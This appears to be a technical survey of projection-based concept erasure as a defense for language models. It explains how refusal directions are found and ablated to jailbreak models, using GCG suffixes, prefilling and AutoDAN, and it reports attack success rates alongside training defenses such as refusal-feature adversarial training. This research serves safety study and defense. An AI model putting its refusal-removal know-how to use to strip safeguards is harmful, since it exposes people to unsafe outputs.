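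*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) shows that erasing a concept succeeds if and only if the resulting vectors have the same mean for every value of the concept. Success means that no linear predictor of the concept can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. This holds for any loss function that is convex in the prediction, including the usual ones for training classifiers.

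One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. A linear prediction has the form b + Wx, so its average over a class equals the prediction at the class mean. For a convex loss, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average prediction. If all classes have the same mean, they also have the same average prediction, and a predictor that always outputs this value does at least as well as the linear predictor.

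This theorem applies to harmful directions computed as a difference of means, μ − ν. Projecting out μ − ν gives the harmful and harmless sets the same mean, so a rank-one projection blocks every linear predictor on those two sets, at the layer and token position where the defender measured them. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection protected word embeddings against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method. The LEACE formula also removes one direction when there are two classes, but it accounts for correlations between coordinates so that the vectors change as little as possible. For parts of speech, a concept with 18 values, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from the language model BERT, while the iterative method removed 360 and still left some of the concept detectable.

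The condition concerns averages over a dataset, but an attacker can choose prompts from a small part of it. *Null It Out* gives the example of biographies in which no linear classifier can predict gender across the whole set, but one can still predict it among the nurses. Similarly, a projection that equalises the means of all harmful and all harmless prompts may leave a clear difference between requests for malware and ordinary coding questions.

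A threshold can also help tell two groups apart even when their means are equal. Suppose all harmful prompts score 0 on some axis, while 90% of harmless prompts score −1 and 10% score +9. Both means are 0, so the theorem applies. But the rule "harmful if the score is between −0.5 and 5" is always right, and even the one-sided rule "harmful if the score is above −0.5" catches every harmful prompt and flags only 10% of the harmless ones. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks one group above another. The layers of a neural network can apply such thresholds.

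### Nonlinear predictors

A concept can also be present without affecting the means. Suppose harmful prompts form two clusters, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless prompts form two others, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all of equal size. Both groups have mean (0, 0), so there is no difference of means to project out. Yet the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every harmful prompt and −1 for every harmless one. The information is in the covariance, or how the coordinates vary together. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found this in image classifiers, where simple projection and LEACE could both leave information that a quadratic predictor recovered.

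*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses a similar arrangement of four clusters to show that one ordinary output layer can be enough to recover the concept. A layer with four classes can assign one to each cluster, so its output reveals the group. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a layer with only two classes cannot leak a two-valued concept in this way. A language model's output layer chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so that proof does not cover it.

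On real embeddings, the amount of recoverable information depends heavily on the classifier. After the 35 rounds of iterative projection, a small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy, while a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM) did no better than chance. In one experiment in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), the results were reversed, with neural networks at chance and an SVM at about 80%. The networks did about as well as the SVM once the vectors had fewer dimensions, so the concept was still present and the networks had failed because they were hard to train. An attack on a projection can fail for the same reason, even if the information it targets is still there.

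In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) projected out a gender direction in a space of nonlinear features. A kernel measures the similarity of two vectors as their dot product in such a space, which can have many more dimensions than the original. The researchers then trained a network to turn the results back into ordinary word vectors. This worked fairly well against a classifier with the same kernel and settings, whose average accuracy fell from over 99% to between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. But a polynomial kernel with different settings still reached 98% accuracy, and a small neural network reached 97%, whichever kernel the defense used.

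*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can both block every nonlinear predictor of a concept and preserve the rest of the data, unless the defender knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the problem largely open, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still describes the guarantees of earlier nonlinear methods as limited.

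However, a trained classifier can recover information that the model never uses. An attacker who only sends prompts cannot change the later layers, which may not respond to the information left after projection. Fine-tuning can change those layers. An experiment in *LEACE* on predicting professions from biographies shows the effect of retraining. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised the correct profession was 0.198 on the original vectors and 0.084 after the projection. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the projected vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

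### What a near miss costs the attacker

Even if the later layers are perfectly linear, the defender may remove slightly the wrong direction. Suppose that harmful behaviour depends on w·x, where w is a unit vector, and that the defender removes r, which has cosine c with w. Then w splits into a part along r and a part perpendicular to it:

w = c r + √(1 − c²) u

where u is a unit vector perpendicular to r. If the attacker adds a push δ to the activation before the projection, w·x changes by

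w·(I − rrᵀ)δ = √(1 − c²) (u·δ)

The most effective push of a given length is along u, and it has √(1 − c²) times the effect that a push of the same length along w would have without the defense. The attacker therefore needs a push 1/√(1 − c²) times as long to get the same change. That is about 1.7 times as long for c = 0.8 and about 7 times as long for c = 0.99.

An uninformed attacker who pushes along w does worse. The projection removes most of the push, and the remainder is only partly aligned with w, so the effect falls to 1 − c² of its original size.

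| Cosine between r and w | Largest effect left | Push needed by an informed attacker | Push needed along w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 60% | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.9 | 44% | 2.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 14% | 7.1 times | 50 times |
| 0.999 | 4.5% | 22 times | 500 times |

At a cosine of 0.99, the two directions are 8 degrees apart, and a test with an attacker who doesn't know r would suggest that the projection forces the attacker to produce a change 50 times as large. An attacker who knows r needs a change only 7 times as large. Neither figure includes what the prompt had already contributed along r, which the projection also deletes and the attacker may have to make up for.

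The same calculation works when harm is spread evenly over m perpendicular directions whose contributions add up, so that w = (w₁ + … + w_m)/√m. Removing k of these directions leaves a vector of length √(1 − k/m), so the attacker needs a push √(m/(m − k)) times as large. With ten directions, the push must be 5% larger if the defense removes one, 41% larger if it removes five, and 3.2 times as large if it removes nine, and the defense stops the attack only if it removes all ten.

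If each of the ten directions can cause the harm by itself, as s can in the earlier three-dimensional example, then removing even nine of them makes the attack no harder for an attacker who knows about the projection.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) proves a related limit for linear effects. At most 1/α² mutually perpendicular pushes, rounded down, can each have at least a fraction α of the effect of the best push of the same length. An attacker who can push ten times harder than the best direction requires (α = 0.1) may therefore have up to 100 perpendicular directions available. Each has a component along w, so a defender who knows w exactly can block them all with one projection, while removing the attacker's directions one at a time may take 100.

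### Random directions

Random directions are much less useful to both attackers and defenders. The squared cosines between a unit vector and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the squared cosine with a random direction averages 1/d. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine is about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so two random directions are almost perpendicular. An attacker must therefore push roughly 64 times harder along a random direction than along w for the same effect.

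An attacker who can search a random subspace needs a smaller push than one limited to a single random direction. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) showed that the smallest push that changes a classifier's answer within a random m-dimensional subspace is about √(d/m) times the smallest push overall, where d is the total number of dimensions. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a push about ten times larger than one who can use them all. The result holds with high probability for linear classifiers, and for nonlinear ones if the boundary between classes is nearly flat. It also matched measurements on deep image classifiers.

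Removing random dimensions is therefore a very inefficient defense. Removing half of them increases the size of the perturbation an attacker needs by only about 41%, and a tenfold increase requires removing 99%. Removing a single direction with a cosine of 0.995 to w achieves the same tenfold increase and leaves the rest of the space unchanged.

### Layers that rebuild the concept

A projection at one layer applies only until the next layer adds its output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed linear information about parts of speech from one layer of BERT and trained new classifiers on the layers after it. When it removed the information from any of the first seven layers, the new classifiers were only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points less accurate than normal.

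Later layers can't contain more information about a concept than the activations they receive, by a result in information theory called the data-processing inequality. But a linear projection leaves nonlinear traces of the concept, and neighbouring words can contain other clues. Later layers can turn these into a form that a linear classifier can read. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) found almost complete recovery in a transformer trained on astronomical data. After LEACE erased a measure of an object's spatial extent, a linear predictor in the second block explained 90.9% of the variance in that measure, compared with 91.2% without the erasure. The study does not establish whether the model recomputed the old representation or formed a new one.

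Language models sometimes compensate for damage even when nobody is attacking them. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, can cause another to make up for it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar effects for individual attention heads, the parallel units within a layer. The repair was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected. These experiments removed whole components instead of directions, so they show only that repair is possible.

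Part of the repair that Rushing and Nanda observed came from normalisation, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size. If a projection removes a quarter of a vector's squared length, the same rescaling makes everything that remains about 15% larger, including any harmful component that the projection missed.

A defender can respond by projecting out r at every layer. Later layers then can't rebuild the concept along r, but they may represent it along a different direction. *LEACE* therefore computes a new projection for each layer in order, using activations that have already passed through the earlier projections. Projections computed separately on the original model may fail because each one changes the activations that the next layer receives.

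Training can also get around the projection. Fel and colleagues trained models with penalties on particular internal concepts and describe three possible outcomes: the concept moves to a different direction, disappears from the layer, or survives in a nonlinear form. In most of their settings, a newly trained linear classifier could still find the concept. This suggests that repeatedly re-estimating the direction during fine-tuning is more likely to work than computing it once.

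### When projection binds

None of this proves that an attacker will succeed, because most of the dimensions that a projection leaves may have nothing to do with harm. In images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular changes that each fooled a simple network, and 15 that each fooled a convolutional one. The number also depends on training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found more than 50 such directions for 30% of the images on a standard classifier, but large sets of them were rare on a model trained to resist attacks. Still, language models may have more routes to harm than these classifiers have to a wrong label, and harmful fine-tuning succeeded in all eight random subspaces that *Safety Anchor* tested.

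There is also direct evidence that removing a few well-chosen directions can disable something a model needs. *LEACE* erased linear information about parts of speech at every layer of several language models. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. The model evidently couldn't make up for the loss with its thousands of remaining dimensions, although nobody searched for inputs that would help it do so.

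A projection can also stop an attack if the attacker's push is limited. Suppose that an undefended attack needs a push of length p and the attacker can manage at most B. In the linear case, the projection succeeds if p/√(1 − c²) is greater than B, or equivalently if

c > √(1 − (p/B)²)

If the attacker can push twice as hard as necessary, the defender needs a cosine above 0.87, and if ten times as hard, above 0.995. An attacker who sends prompts can move the activations only as far as some text will move them, and too strong a steering vector usually makes the output incoherent. A fine-tuning provider can limit the size of the weight update. But these limits are hard to measure, and an attacker with the weights can choose a push of any size.

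Projection gives its strongest guarantee when everything harmful has to pass through the projected point. *Null It Out* proposes projecting just before a classifier's final linear layer, which has no other input. If the final layer's decision depends only on the removed component, no change to the earlier layers can affect that decision. The guarantee holds only if the projection covers every path to the output, including any connection that skips the layer, and the attacker cannot change anything after the projection.

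Language models meet these conditions less easily. A defender can project the whole residual stream at every token position just before the output layer, so that nothing bypasses the projection. But harmfulness is a property of a whole answer, and the output layer determines only one token at a time. Each token goes back into the model as input, and all the earlier layers can use it in computing the next one. Removing a direction at the output can make certain tokens less likely, but the model may still be able to give the same harmful instructions in other words. Output anchoring, which constrains a model's outputs during fine-tuning, is meant to create a similar bottleneck without requiring the defender to list the harmful directions in the weights.

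## Do refusal and harmfulness lie in one direction or many?

The number of directions a projection must remove to stop a harmful behaviour depends on how the model represents that behaviour. Most experiments on this question study refusal, which is easy to detect and can be switched off. By removing refusal, these experiments show how many directions can control a safety-related behaviour. Fewer experiments measure harmfulness separately, and they suggest that recognising harm, refusing a request and writing a harmful answer depend on partly different parts of the model.

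### The single refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues first removed their refusal direction while the models processed 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The models normally refuse nearly all of these instructions, but without the direction they refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. The researchers then added the direction while the models processed harmless instructions, and the models refused those. The researchers concluded that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

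"Necessary" means only that removing this direction stopped refusal. Removing other directions may also stop it, and later researchers found some that do. The effect also varies between models. In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) repeated the removal on eight models with their own prompts and grader. After they removed one difference-of-means direction, Qwen2.5-3B answered 88% of harmful requests, Llama-3-8B answered 15% and Llama-2-7B answered none. Arditi's team had reported 22.6% for Llama-2-7B, which Piras and colleagues could not reproduce.

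### What "many directions" can mean

The claim that refusal has many directions can mean three things. Many directions may correlate with refusal, so that a classifier could predict refusal from any of them. Many may cause refusal, so that adding any one of them makes the model refuse. Or stopping refusal may require removing many directions.

Removing one direction can stop refusal even when refusal depends on two. For example, let a and b be an activation's components along two perpendicular directions, and suppose the model refuses exactly when a + b is greater than 1.5. A typical harmful prompt has a = b = 1 and a typical harmless one has a = b = 0, so both components correlate perfectly with refusal on these prompts. Adding 2 along either direction makes the model refuse a harmless prompt, so both can also cause refusal. But removing either direction on a typical harmful prompt leaves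 a total of 1, which is too low to trigger refusal.

Suppose instead that the model refuses whenever either component is greater than 0.5. The correlations and the effects of adding 2 are the same as before, but stopping refusal now requires removing both directions.

An attacker changes the number of directions that matter, even when the components add up. Suppose the behaviour is harmful and the defender removes a. An input with b = 2 still triggers it, although the defense would have appeared complete in a test on typical prompts. The defender could instead remove both directions, or only the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, along which the two contributions add up.

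### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of taking the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They trained a vector so that removing it would make the model answer harmful prompts but leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless prompts. Removing the trained directions had fewer side effects than removing the difference of means. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 before any change, 47.8 after the difference of means was removed, and 51.4 after the trained direction was removed.

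They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A cone of dimension N consists of all the combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where the vectors b₁ to b_N are perpendicular, each λ is zero or positive, and at least one is positive. Negative values are excluded because they could work against refusal. The researchers trained the vectors so that directions sampled from inside the cone would also control refusal, and they found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

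Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured attack success after removing each one. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

These tests, which removed one direction at a time, show that many different rank-one projections can suppress refusal, but they provide little evidence about whether a rank-five projection is necessary. Refusing when a + b > 1.5 would produce the same pattern in two dimensions, since removing either direction is enough to suppress refusal.

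#### Perpendicular directions that interact

Removing one direction, r, from a layer's activations leaves the component along a perpendicular direction, v, unchanged at that layer. But a later layer might use the component along r to compute what it adds along v, so removing r could also weaken v in later activations.

Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in practice. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, then tracked both through the layers on 128 harmful instructions. Removing either weakened the other in later layers. Counting perpendicular directions can therefore overstate the number of separate mechanisms.

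The researchers proposed a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the cosine between the other and the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several refusal directions that passed, although attack success fell as they looked for more. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the standard difference of means. Removing differences of means taken from several layers gave no such improvement.

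Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence of several distinct mechanisms. The same result could come from one mechanism that adds up several inputs, since removing more inputs would lower the total further. The method also trained every direction towards the same example answers, which came from the model with the difference of means removed. The researchers acknowledge that these shared targets may keep the method from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and that other regions controlling refusal may remain undiscovered.

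In a further experiment, the GCG prompt search found suffixes that suppressed one of the independent directions. The suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction from the activations. This matters for attackers who can only send text, because it shows that a prompt can suppress a direction that the difference of means does not capture.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

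Models decline requests for reasons other than safety. For example, a question may lack the information needed to answer it or assume that the model has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate difference of means for each of 11 categories of requests that models decline, using Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The categories included hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, unsupported tasks and incomplete questions. On Gemma, the cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety categories were more similar to each other than to those for categories about missing information or capabilities.

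Adding these directions had much the same effect whichever one the researchers chose. Their test had 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, selected so that the unmodified model refused half of each. On Gemma, adding any of the 11 directions raised refusal to between 92% and 100% on the first group and between 93% and 100% on the second. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob. Rates this high could hide differences between directions, but the researchers also tried weaker settings and found the same trade-off, with the non-safety directions taking effect slightly more gradually. There were exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete questions on Qwen, which left both rates near 50%.

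The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. Adding the direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals that mentioned not being human. Directions from the harm categories produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

Removing the safety direction showed larger differences. Refusals in the safety categories collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and humanising requests. Something other than the safety direction must have been contributing to those refusals.

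Joad and colleagues also removed each direction and measured the share of previously refused prompts, pooled across all categories, that the model no longer refused. Removing the general safety direction ended 12.5% of these refusals on Qwen, 14.1% on Llama and 1.8% on Gemma. These figures are hard to reconcile with a collapse of refusal in all the safety categories, though the two tests may differ in ways that matter. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories ended 87.1% of refusals on Qwen, 69.5% on Llama and 81.1% on Gemma.

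Because the mixed direction is a single direction, its success suggests that the 11 categories share a large common component, and that a sample from one category estimates this component badly. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features active across all the categories and a longer list of features specific to one or a few, which supports this interpretation. Each category's direction could then be a different mixture of the shared core and the more specific features.

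### How many directions removal takes

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tried to measure directly how many directions control refusal. They call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if control improves as more directions are used, up to t, and then levels off. Adding the directions must induce the behaviour, and removing them must suppress it. Replies count as successes only if they are coherent, because a broken model also stops refusing.

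Wang and colleagues found that removing one direction was enough to suppress refusals that came from safety training in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and that removing up to five brought little or no improvement. Several different directions, built in three ways from the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, worked about equally well. All three methods worked on Qwen, but principal component analysis did not work reliably on Llama. That method subtracts the average difference before looking for directions, so it may have discarded the most useful one.

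The result changed completely when the researchers instructed the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones. They built new subspaces from pairs of refusing and helpful replies, but removing even five directions failed. Llama kept refusing, and Qwen's replies became incoherent. Subspaces built from safety refusals also did little to suppress these refusals. Identical-looking replies can come from different activations, so a projection that blocks one way of producing a behaviour may leave another.

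#### Larger models

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) is a small workshop study run on a single laptop. It includes an independent rerun of the difference of means and the cone method. The new method trains a classifier on harmful and harmless activations, then ranks directions by how much they change its output. This takes seconds, while the cone method takes hours on the same machine. The table shows the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, that each model answered after the directions were removed.

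| Model | No removal | Difference of means | 1 ranked direction | 3 ranked directions | 5 ranked directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing one direction eliminated most refusals in the smallest Qwen3 model but few in the two largest. Removing ten random directions had no effect on refusal in the 8B and 14B models, so damage alone does not explain the drop in refusals there. In the 1.7B model, though, removing random directions raised the share of harmful answers from 22% to 45%.

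The table is weaker evidence about the number of directions than it may seem. The method removes the first direction completely but only part of each later one, in proportion to its importance. The cone method reached just 34% on Qwen3-8B with five directions, so the count depends on how the researcher finds them. The 14B model's low figures could mean that its refusal occupies many more directions or that the method found the wrong ones. Winninger considers measurement the most serious limitation, because changing the grading model's instructions can change the scores.

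Piras and colleagues found large gains from using several directions on other model families. They divided the activations of harmful prompts into 16 neighbouring groups, computed a refusal direction for each, and searched for the most effective combination of two to seven directions. Attack success rose from 15% with the standard single direction to 88% on Llama-3-8B, and from 39% to 96% on Gemma-2-9B. On Llama-2-7B, it was 7.5% with two directions and 59% with seven. Even on a Mistral model trained to resist jailbreaks, attack success rose from 5% to 26%.

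Some of this improvement comes from the search rather than the number of directions. The standard direction was a plain average, while the combinations were chosen from up to 512 trials for their success on harmful prompts. On Gemma-2-9B, a single direction trained with the method of Wollschläger and colleagues reached 92%, close to the 96% of the best combination. On Llama-2-7B, the same method reached only 1%, so a better choice of single direction was not enough there.

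Several of the combined directions also had moderate or high cosine similarities with each other and with the standard direction, so they were not perpendicular. Piras and colleagues argue that refusal occupies a curved region with many related directions, and that a search restricted to perpendicular directions may miss useful ones.

### The case for one dominant direction

A model can have many refusal directions even if one of them has most of the effect. Young summarises a study of Llama-3-8B in which one dominant direction governed refusal, while smaller perpendicular ones, such as a direction for role-play, modified it. Young concludes that even if a model represents refusal in many dimensions, an attacker may not have to remove many of them.

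Winninger's own results give this view some support. The attack was much less effective when it removed the other ranked directions but left the first in place. Adding the first direction made Qwen3-8B refuse harmless requests, but adding the second soon produced nonsense, and adding the third or fourth had no clear effect. The later directions seem to support refusal once it has started but seem unable to start it.

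The dominant-direction view fits Wang and colleagues' results on safety refusals and the success of the mixed direction in Joad and colleagues' experiments. It fits Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B less well, because no method tested so far has removed most of their refusals with a single direction. All of these models have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about models of 70 billion or more, which might have more redundant ways to refuse.

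A single direction that controls refusal on ordinary prompts may fail to control it under attack. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies a jailbreak in which the attacker supplies the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. Across Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, a classifier using the full activation predicted refusal better than the best single direction, by 0.06 to 0.12 AUROC. Under a strong version of the attack, adding a refusal direction restored no refusals at any steering strength tested. The prediction gap may be specific to Qwen, because in SmolLM2-1.7B, the one other model with usable data, a single direction predicted refusal as well as the full activation did.

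### Recognising harm without refusing

A refusal direction may not represent harmfulness at all. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting markers that follow the instruction.

The model's mistakes help distinguish harmfulness from refusal. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they resembled those for requests it answers. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused resembled other harmless requests at the first position and refused requests at the second. The earlier position thus mainly carries information about harmfulness, and the later one about whether the model will refuse.

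Zhao and colleagues tested whether the model uses the two signals differently, which a correlation like this would not show, with an experiment in which harmfulness and refusal call for opposite answers. After each harmless instruction, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". Without the extra question, either direction could make the model refuse, so a researcher who measures only refusals would miss the difference.

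Some jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues tested suppressed the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also hardly changed its harmfulness signal. Their detector, which uses this signal to identify harmful prompts, was correct on 75% of persuasive jailbreaks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate moderation model. *HARC* (2026) also finds separable harmfulness and refusal directions, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model starts its answer. It proposes fine-tuning that ties the two directions together.

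#### Fifty-five types of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) studied how many directions harmfulness occupies. They trained a linear classifier on activations from Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 types of harm, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate. Each classifier's weights define one direction.

The 55 directions were almost parallel. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined energy. But when the researchers projected out each classifier's direction and trained a new classifier on what remained of the activations, accuracy was still high. The second set of directions was also nearly parallel, though less so.

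The near-perfect alignment may partly reflect the training data. Each type of harm had ten prompts, and all 55 classifiers took their ten harmless examples from the same collection of ordinary instructions. A direction that separates those instructions from everything else would help every classifier. The classifiers averaged 90% accuracy on similar data and 65% on prompts from other sources.

Shah and colleagues also tested the directions as a defense, in one of the few experiments that project out harmfulness itself. On 100 harmful prompts, the model gave safe responses 89% of the time before the projection and 91% after it, whether the researchers removed all 55 directions or only the dominant one. The high starting rate left little room to improve, but the projection only reduced the number of unsafe responses from 11 to 9, even though nobody was trying to get around it.

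Subtracting a fixed amount of the dominant direction worked much better, cutting the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50%. Some of the advantage may come from the fact that subtraction, unlike projection, can push the component along that direction well below zero, towards values the classifiers associate with harmless text. The experiment also gives no reason to expect a projection to remove a model's ability to cause harm, because the classifiers detect harmful subject matter, and a model could lose that information and still be able to write malware.

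### Producing a harmful answer

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied that ability more directly. They first jailbroke each model and collected its harmful answers. For every weight W, they then calculated

I = W · ∂L/∂W

where L is the loss on those answers. This estimates how setting the weight to zero would affect the loss. A negative score means that the loss would rise and the harmful answer would become less likely. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for harmless tasks.

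Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. The reduction held against several jailbreaks, including one that removed refusal and supplied the opening of a harmful answer. Under that attack, the models often produced incoherent text instead of usable instructions. The models kept most of their other abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including ones for financial advice.

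The harmful-generation weights appear to serve many kinds of harm. When Orgad and colleagues removed weights chosen using only malware examples, the models also produced less hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Removing weights chosen using the other types of harm had similarly broad effects. Removing the weights for either refusal or harmful generation left the other intact. Models without the harmful-generation weights could still detect and explain harm once the researchers supplied the start of an answer to get past their refusals.

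Changing even a small shared set of weights can affect a model's outputs in many different directions. In a model with 8 billion weights, 0.0005% is still 40,000 weights, which can be spread across many layers. Orgad and colleagues found that refusal depended on a short run of consecutive layers, while harmful generation was spread over more of the model. A projection at one layer is therefore less likely to be enough to remove harmful generation than to remove refusal.

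The separation also depends on training. In models without safety training, the researchers could not reduce harmful answers without losing a similar amount of general ability. Across successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, the separation beyond refusal appeared only after training on preferences between safe and unsafe answers.

Even where the separation existed, removing the weights behind harmful answers did not erase the underlying knowledge. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored harmful answers, although some looked like instructions but had no useful content. Removing the weights also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Emergent misalignment depended on a different set of weights, so a defense built around harmful answers may miss other kinds of harmful behaviour.

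### Consequences for a defender

The sample used to estimate a direction can matter more than the number of directions removed. Removing a single direction computed from all 11 refusal categories had a much larger effect than removing one computed from general safety prompts. By analogy, a defender should estimate a harmful direction from varied examples before deciding that they need a higher-rank projection. If one direction estimated this way covers as much as several poorly chosen ones, removing it also does less damage to the rest of the model.

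Projecting out the wrong direction could make a model less safe. Zhao and colleagues showed that adding the harmfulness direction makes a model refuse, so removing it could weaken refusal. A defender may do better to monitor that direction, especially since it persists through some jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks that change the model's behavior.

Refusal experiments also probably undercount the directions a defender must remove to stop an informed attacker. After removing refusal from a model, researchers test it on ordinary harmful prompts and don't search for prompts that would make it refuse again. An attacker facing a projection defense does search for ways to restore the harmful behaviour. A closer comparison would remove the refusal direction and then optimise prompts, or vectors in the orthogonal complement, to restore refusal. If that worked easily, removing one direction would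 have been enough in the earlier experiments only because nobody had tried to restore refusal through the others.

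## Does spreading an effect over many directions defeat projection?

Refusal removal reverses the roles in a projection defense. The attacker projects out a direction, and the developer tries to make refusal survive. Since 2024, several groups have trained or edited models for this purpose. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on whether a behaviour can survive a projection that someone has prepared for.

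A prepared model can survive the removal of one estimated direction, sometimes with almost no loss of refusal. Its advantage shrinks when the attacker removes directions repeatedly, and an edit that doesn't depend on an estimated direction sometimes succeeds where direction-based removal fails. Whether refusal has spread over more directions is also less clear than some of the papers suggest, because moving or hiding the refusal signal can also help a model survive removal.

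### Practising without the refusal direction

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests even with their refusal direction removed. In some training passes, they subtracted the direction from the residual stream at every layer and still rewarded the model for refusing. They recomputed the direction every few steps because fine-tuning changes the activations. The finished model runs without projection.

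In the two-component example from the previous section, the model refuses when a + b is greater than 1.5. Training it to refuse without a pushes it towards a rule in which b alone is enough.

On Llama-3-8B, refusal removal succeeded on 53.3% of harmful requests before this training and 10.4% after it. The rate fell from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma-7B. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered the rate only to 50.8% on Llama, so almost all of the improvement there came from training without the direction. On Gemma, ordinary refusal training alone lowered the rate to 44.2%.

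A later retest was much less favourable. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained this defense and five others on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using each defense's published settings. They scored harm from 0 to 1 and let the attacker choose the most effective layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, which Yu and colleagues had not tested, removing a single direction gave a harm score of 0.801 without a defense and 0.734 with refusal-feature training. Three of the four other attacks produced higher harm scores on the trained model than on the original.

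*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRefusal, which computes the refusal direction once, before training, and then removes it at randomly chosen layers and token positions during training. Some training examples also begin with the opening words of a harmful answer, so that the model learns to refuse partway through. Training took about 45 minutes on one GPU. Afterward, the refusal-removal attack succeeded on 0.2% of requests for Llama-3-8B, down from 92.5%, and on none for Gemma-7B, down from 78.9%. It still succeeded on 36.9% for Llama-2-7B, down from 90.4%.

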